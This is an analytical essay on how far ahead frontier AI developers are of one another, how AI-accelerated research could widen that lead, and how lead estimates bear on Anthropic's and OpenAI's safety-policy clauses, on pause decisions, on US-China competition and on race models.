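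Theft would be the fastest way to catch up, since a company that stole a leader's weights would immediately have an equal model. Arbel and Tokson mention one known breach of a major AI company's systems and think others may have gone unnoticed.

Some technologies stay hard to copy for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Leads in both depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people learn on the job, while most knowledge about AI spreads through papers, products and people. This is a good reason to expect AI leads to stay shorter than those of the best chip-equipment makers, but they could still grow beyond a few months, particularly if developers publish less and keep their best models private.

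### Whether AI research will widen leads

If AI speeds up AI research, a leader with better models could improve faster than its followers and pull away. Suppose a leader is four ECI points ahead and both companies have been gaining 14 points a year. The table shows where they would stand after six months at different speeds:

| Leader's points per year | Follower's points per year | Gap after six months (points) | Time since the leader was at the follower's level (months) | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level (months) |
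|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 28 | 28 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 28 | 21 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 28 | 14 | 11 | 4.7 | 9.4 |

If AI speeds everyone up equally, the lead in months gets shorter. If only the leader speeds up, the follower soon needs nine months to catch up, but the usual method of measuring a lag, comparing past dates, still shows a lead of less than five months. This method would therefore be slow to show that a leader was pulling further ahead.

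The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026 and is summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, which may mean that part of Anthropic's gain was catching up with its rivals.

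Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In a document published in August, the company estimated that the speed-up was less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document called it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's public estimate with its private one, and in this case the public estimate made the company look slower.

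METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15 (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). By early November, Anthropic had acknowledged in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

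In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

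Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements can both be true. If research gets harder as models improve, AI may do much of the work while progress continues at its old rate. Google's pace may also have changed after October, or Kavukcuoglu's wording may have been looser than the report's. Only the internal index for November would help settle this.

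Even a real speed-up at one company doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and think shortages of chips and electricity will slow the leader. A follower can also use the leader's released model for its own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that this may be the largest drawback of releasing a model, and that Anthropic has begun trying to block such use.

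A leader could avoid the problem by keeping its best research model to itself, as Anthropic did with Model 2. For now, there is little sign that any company is pulling ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were level or nearly level on the ECI in October, and the October proofs suggest that at least two of them were close internally. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, so how close the companies have been recently is a weak basis for predicting the next lead.

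### What disclosure would add

The easiest improvement would be for each developer to publish the date its staff first used each model. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, so its holding time is known to the day. If every developer did the same, outsiders could correct their comparisons for past models. They would still know nothing about a model before its release, or about one that is never released.

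Regular reports on internal models would partly fill that gap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, describes three regulatory frameworks that require developers to report on the risks of using models internally. These reports cover safeguards and remaining dangers, so they don't have to show how a model compares with a rival's. They can also come late. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 a month after the end of the period its report covered, and a month is a large part of a two- or three-month lead.

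A confidential comparison would be more informative. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers don't intend. A government body with similar access could run the same tests on each company's best model in the same week. It could publish a rough result, such as "the leading two are within three months of each other", and keep the scores and methods private.

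Developers' main objection to disclosure is that it helps competitors, which was also Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. METR said some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. The objection is strongest for training methods and detailed scores. It applies somewhat even to a bare announcement, because rivals can benefit from learning that something is possible, as o1 showed. It is much weaker for the date a model was first used internally, if the developer publishes that date when it releases the model, because rivals can then test the model themselves.

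## What racing and pause arguments need from a lead estimate

Lead estimates already affect what AI companies have promised to do. Anthropic has promised to delay its most advanced models if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, and OpenAI has said it may relax its safeguards if a rival has an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Arguments for racing and for pausing also rely on lead estimates, but they don't all need the same one. An estimate good enough to justify a six-week delay may not help decide whether to delay for a year.

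### Anthropic's promise to delay

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed to pausing the training or release of any model that could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards couldn't keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). But Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this exception made all the commitments conditional in principle, although many readers took the pause to be binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

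Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises delay only in the situations listed in Appendix A of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2.

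One of these situations depends directly on a lead. If Anthropic has or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and release. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

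A model is highly capable if it passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing much of the research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet it. Anthropic may therefore be close to having a highly capable model.

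It is much less likely to have clear evidence that its competitors are not. OpenAI and Google were level or nearly level with Anthropic on the ECI in October, and both have unreleased models that Anthropic can't test. The policy also doesn't define "soon" or "clear evidence". Suppose "soon" means within six months and "clear evidence" means 90% confidence. If the typical error (standard deviation) in a lead estimate is four months, Anthropic's best estimate of its lead over a rival would have to be:

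6 + 1.28 × 4 = 11.1 months

No model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for even 100 days. The condition must also hold for every competitor. If there are three, and each has a 90% chance of needing more than six months to catch up, the chance that all three do is only 73%, assuming their progress is independent. Anthropic would need an unusually large lead, and unusually good information about it, before the condition required a delay.

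Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them only if competitors had weaker ones. Under its current policy, it starts from weaker commitments and strengthens them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, it is now free to continue, whereas before it would have kept the strong safeguards in place. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation in the appendix applies, but says it may pause in other situations and would strongly consider doing so.

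One reasonable defence of the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced a very expensive pause. Williams and Freund were critical at first but concluded that admitting the constraints was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. However, the new wording creates a similar incentive, because a company doesn't have to delay under that clause unless it concludes that it has a clear lead.

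Anthropic's own managers judge whether it has such a lead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report and on what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report if comparisons with other developers' risks play a major part in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic has to publish an analysis of its competitors only when it uses such a comparison to justify continuing despite high risk across the industry. If it decides that its lead is too small to allow a delay, the policy doesn't require it to publish an estimate of that lead.

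### OpenAI's clause and the evidence about rivals

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, concerns a rival that may already have caught up. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London, reprints the clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with high or critical capability in a dangerous field and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information that supports this.

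The three promises treat doubt differently:

| Promise | What the company needs to know | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Whether a rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Whether every rival is still far from a highly capable model | No required delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards stay |

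OpenAI's wording is therefore more cautious under uncertainty, even though it allows a company to weaken safeguards while Anthropic's lead clause can only add a delay. Overestimating a rival makes both companies less careful. OpenAI might relax safeguards that were still useful, and Anthropic might decide not to delay because it believes it has no lead.

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen developers with published safety frameworks took some account of rivals' models. GovAI's researchers doubt that companies can make such comparisons well. Even a company's own model is hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without establishing that the model needed them. A rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests, and its model's behaviour alone doesn't reveal every safeguard. According to Williams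 and colleagues, companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

Even correct information about a rival may not justify weaker safeguards. A company might argue that its safeguards are pointless because a terrorist could use the rival's model, but that is true only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. The risk of harmful health advice also rises with the number of people using unsafe models, so a second unsafe model adds to it. The researchers find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it reduce safety because a competitor had killed more passengers.

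### The odds of losing a lead during a pause

Suppose a company estimates that it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, with a standard deviation of four months. It stops for three months while the rival continues at its usual speed. The company loses its lead if the true lead was under three months. If the errors follow a bell curve:

chance of losing the lead = Φ((pause − estimated lead) ÷ standard deviation)

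Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Here the result is Φ(−0.75), or about 23%. If the estimate is three months too high, the curve should be centred on three months instead of six, and the chance is 50%. The table gives the chance that the company is behind after pauses of different lengths:

| Length of pause | Estimate of six months is right on average | Estimate is three months too high | Estimate is three months too low |
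|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 23% | 1% |
| 1 month | 11% | 31% | 2% |
| 3 months | 23% | 50% | 7% |
| 6 months | 50% | 77% | 23% |

Part of this risk exists even without a pause, because a company with this estimate has a 7% chance of already being behind. A three-month pause therefore adds 16 percentage points, or 27 if the estimate is three months too high.

Whether 23% is acceptable depends on what the pause achieves and what happens if the rival gets ahead. Let B be the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe if the company pauses and keeps its lead, and C the increase if a less careful rival takes over. The pause is worthwhile if:

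chance of losing the lead < B ÷ (B + C)

With invented figures of 2 percentage points for B and 6 for C, the limit is 25%. If a company accurately estimates its lead at six months, a pause is barely justified and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 points on average. If its estimate is three months too high, the same pause raises the chance by 2 points.

Underestimating a lead can also be harmful. Suppose a company thinks it is three months ahead, puts its chance of losing the lead at 50%, and decides not to pause. If its estimate should have been nine months, the real chance was only 7%, and the company missed a chance to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 percentage points. Nobody will notice the mistake, because a pause that never happened doesn't attract bad press.

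The result depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is. If C is 1 point instead of 6, the limit rises to 67%, so the pause is justified even at 50%. Two people who agree that the lead is six months can therefore still disagree about pausing if one thinks the rival is reckless and the other thinks it is only slightly worse than the leader.

The calculation also assumes that a three-month pause sets progress back by three months. The setback may be much smaller if a company stops only part of its work. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says the delay is to a model's release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to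 Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, treats it as a six-week delay to the main stage of a model's training while other research continued. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, built a model of AI progress in which such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate.

A company with an estimated lead of six months would have about a 7% chance of being behind. If Anthropic's own progress slipped by three days, a delay that short would leave the chance at about 7%. Stopping all work for six weeks would raise it to about 12%. A company that says it has given up six weeks of its lead should therefore specify what it stopped.

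### Spending a lead on safety

The simplest argument for having a lead is that the leader can use it to make its models safer. That argument depends on an estimate of how long the lead will last, not just how large it is now, and the estimate has to cover the capability that makes the model dangerous. Graham's range of six to 18 months did cover that capability, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview within three weeks.

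In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study.

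The best objection is that no company has had nearly that large a lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were between a few weeks and three months apart during 2026, so a company that wanted a year for safety would have to get most of it from an agreement with its rivals. Lifland thinks that even a year or two would be too short, and that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development.

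Short delays can still be useful when there is a specific task to finish. Anthropic held back new models because the filters meant to block misuse weren't yet good enough, and six weeks may well be long enough to improve a filter. A company planning such a delay needs only a rough estimate of its lead, provided it accepts that it might lose that lead.

For now, the slowdowns on offer are small. Anthropic has said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland views it more favorably, estimating that if the rule lasted throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

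In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also defends Anthropic's record by saying that the company has often given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This may be true, but he doesn't say how many months Anthropic lost by doing so, so readers can't compare the sacrifice with the size of the lead.

### Staying ahead of China

In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It argued that tighter limits on chip exports and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic expects that if China is close behind, companies will release products without proper precautions and governments will avoid regulation for fear of losing. A large lead would remove some of that pressure, and Anthropic thinks it would also make China more willing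 to cooperate on safety.

The estimate of the current lead is sound. Chinese models lagged by a median of about five months on the ECI in 2026, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Anthropic's target for the lead needs much stronger evidence, because a five-month lead would have to become two to five times as long. Anthropic bases the target on the American advantage in computing power, but that advantage has so far been a poor predictor of the lead's length. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma held despite contrary evidence.

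Even if the target is achievable, a national lead doesn't remove competition between American companies. If China were two years behind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be weeks or months apart and under pressure to release first. A national lead would allow more time for safety work only if the government, or an agreement between the companies, slowed all of them together. In Anthropic's favour, the government might find it easier to impose a slowdown if it wasn't worried about China.

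Others think the United States already leads by enough to be careful. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* bases this view on computing power, arguing that it largely determines a model's quality and that better methods soon spread between countries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions.

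What these arguments need from a lead estimate depends on how much delay the precautions would cause. Amodei has suggested that the law should require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If only American companies had to wait, the rule could use up between two-fifths and all of a five-month lead over China.

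The same formula gives rough odds for a complete stop. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the best American model on the ECI, with a 90% margin of about 3.5 months either way. On those figures, a three-month halt by every American developer would have given Moonshot about a 26% chance of catching up or overtaking. If the lag had fallen to about two months by November, as Raschka's scores suggest, the chance would be 68% with the same margin. A year-long halt would almost certainly have ended the American lead by either estimate, unless Chinese progress depends so heavily on copying American models that it would have slowed too.

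### Close rivals and unilateral pauses

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, its rivals are close enough that they would soon pass it. It says it would then lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models, and the world would be no safer. This argument depends on Anthropic's lead being short, which the evidence supports. But it also depends on rivals being less careful than the company that pauses and not following its example.

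Falling behind may be less permanent than the argument suggests. Google was about five months behind in August 2026 and level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by late October. Copying, published research and movement of staff shorten a leader's advantage, and they would also help a company catch up after a pause. Amodei himself says Anthropic can still push rivals to adopt safer practices when it isn't in front, though less powerfully. Rivals also sometimes stop at about the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their riskier training after the Hugging Face break-in.

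This reply will get weaker if AI speeds up AI research. A company that gave up three months might then face a rival improving twice as fast, and the gap might keep growing. The leading companies show little sign of this yet, but this possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that recent history shows how far a pause would set a company back.

### Pausing together

The case for a coordinated pause depends less on who is ahead. If everyone stops for six months and restarts together, the gaps between them stay the same, whatever their size. Amodei makes this argument for a coordinated slowdown, though he rejects a complete stop. He thinks a slowdown could preserve companies' commercial positions and the American lead.

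A pause agreement needs a way to detect cheating. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country or company that secretly kept developing AI might take the lead (龙, in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*).

An estimate of the lead shows how quickly inspectors would have to work:

time to catch a cheat < cheat's lag at the start ÷ cheat's speed

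If a developer five months behind the leader secretly breaks a pause and keeps working at its usual speed, it reaches the leader's frozen level in five months. If secrecy halves its speed, inspectors have ten months to detect the violation before the developer catches up. A developer that starts level with the leader is ahead from the first day, so an agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would need nearly continuous monitoring. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators access to its models similar to an employee's, which would help, but no comparable arrangement covers Chinese developers.

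The gaps also affect whether anyone signs a pause agreement. A pause suits the leader, which keeps its position, so a follower may refuse. Lifland nevertheless proposes that the United States stop AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback needs a more accurate lead estimate than almost any other proposal, because developers would have to know at all times how close China was in order to set their speed.

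### Race talk as lobbying

Some critics think companies talk about a race mainly to get what they want from governments. Companies do gain from exaggerating a rival's progress when they ask for subsidies or lighter regulation. Calls for a slowdown attract the same suspicion. 龙 reports that critics saw Anthropic's June essay as an attempt to use regulation against competitors, and that one market commentator summarized it as a request to stop development and let Anthropic stay ahead.

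A developer's policy motive is a good reason to check its estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, yet its estimate of the lead over China agrees with independent testers' findings. Motive is a stronger objection to claims that nobody can test, such as a forecast that one set of policies will produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It can also affect which competitor a company chooses for comparison. A company can give an accurate figure for the lead over China and leave out that its closest competitor is another American company.

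### Race models and the case for publishing estimates

Better estimates seem obviously useful, but in some models of a race they make things worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score wins:

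score = capability − safety

Suppose the chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's level of safety, and that two teams each think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If each team knows the other's capability, the trailing team is willing to drop all its precautions, so the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, which is the most it can have and still win. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. When the teams are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. If each team thinks a rival's victory is only half as bad as a disaster, the leader can be twice as safe with the same lead.

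The average risk depends on what the teams know. These are the results for two completely hostile teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Winner's level of safety | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only its own | Half its capability | 67% |
| Both | Its lead over the rival | 67% |

The paper concludes that information raises the risk. In this example, though, the whole increase comes from teams learning their own capability, which real developers already know. Learning the rival's capability as well doesn't change the average risk, but it makes the race safer if the teams turn out to be far apart and more dangerous if they are close.

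The later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager is more favorable to publication, except where a small edge in performance nearly decides the winner. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume the extreme case, in which any edge decides the winner. AI development has so far looked less extreme, since first place on the ECI has passed between companies every few weeks without putting any of them out of the race. That could change if one company automates its research well before the others.

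Both models leave out things that matter in practice, including regulators, the possibility of more than one winner, and a second round in which a loser can recover. In both, the published information is also always correct. If developers wrongly believe that a rival is about to overtake them, they may cut safety unnecessarily, and an accurate estimate would help prevent that.

Both models predict that information does harm when the leading companies are nearly level, as they were in late 2026. But public rankings already show that the companies are close, so hiding better estimates of the same gaps would do little to calm the race. Publishing the estimates would help investors and legislators check what companies say.

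The case for keeping some of the supporting evidence private is stronger, because publishing it could help followers catch up, and the models don't include this effect. According to Zinner, the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment included forecasts of how future AI models would perform, which an outsider would need to judge how long Anthropic's lead might last. METR says much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the question.

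A published range would be more useful than a single figure. A company that estimates its lead at six months, with a standard deviation of four months, and accepts at most a 10% chance of ending up behind can pause for less than four weeks. If better tests cut the standard deviation to two months, it can pause for almost three and a half months, even though its estimated lead is still six months.
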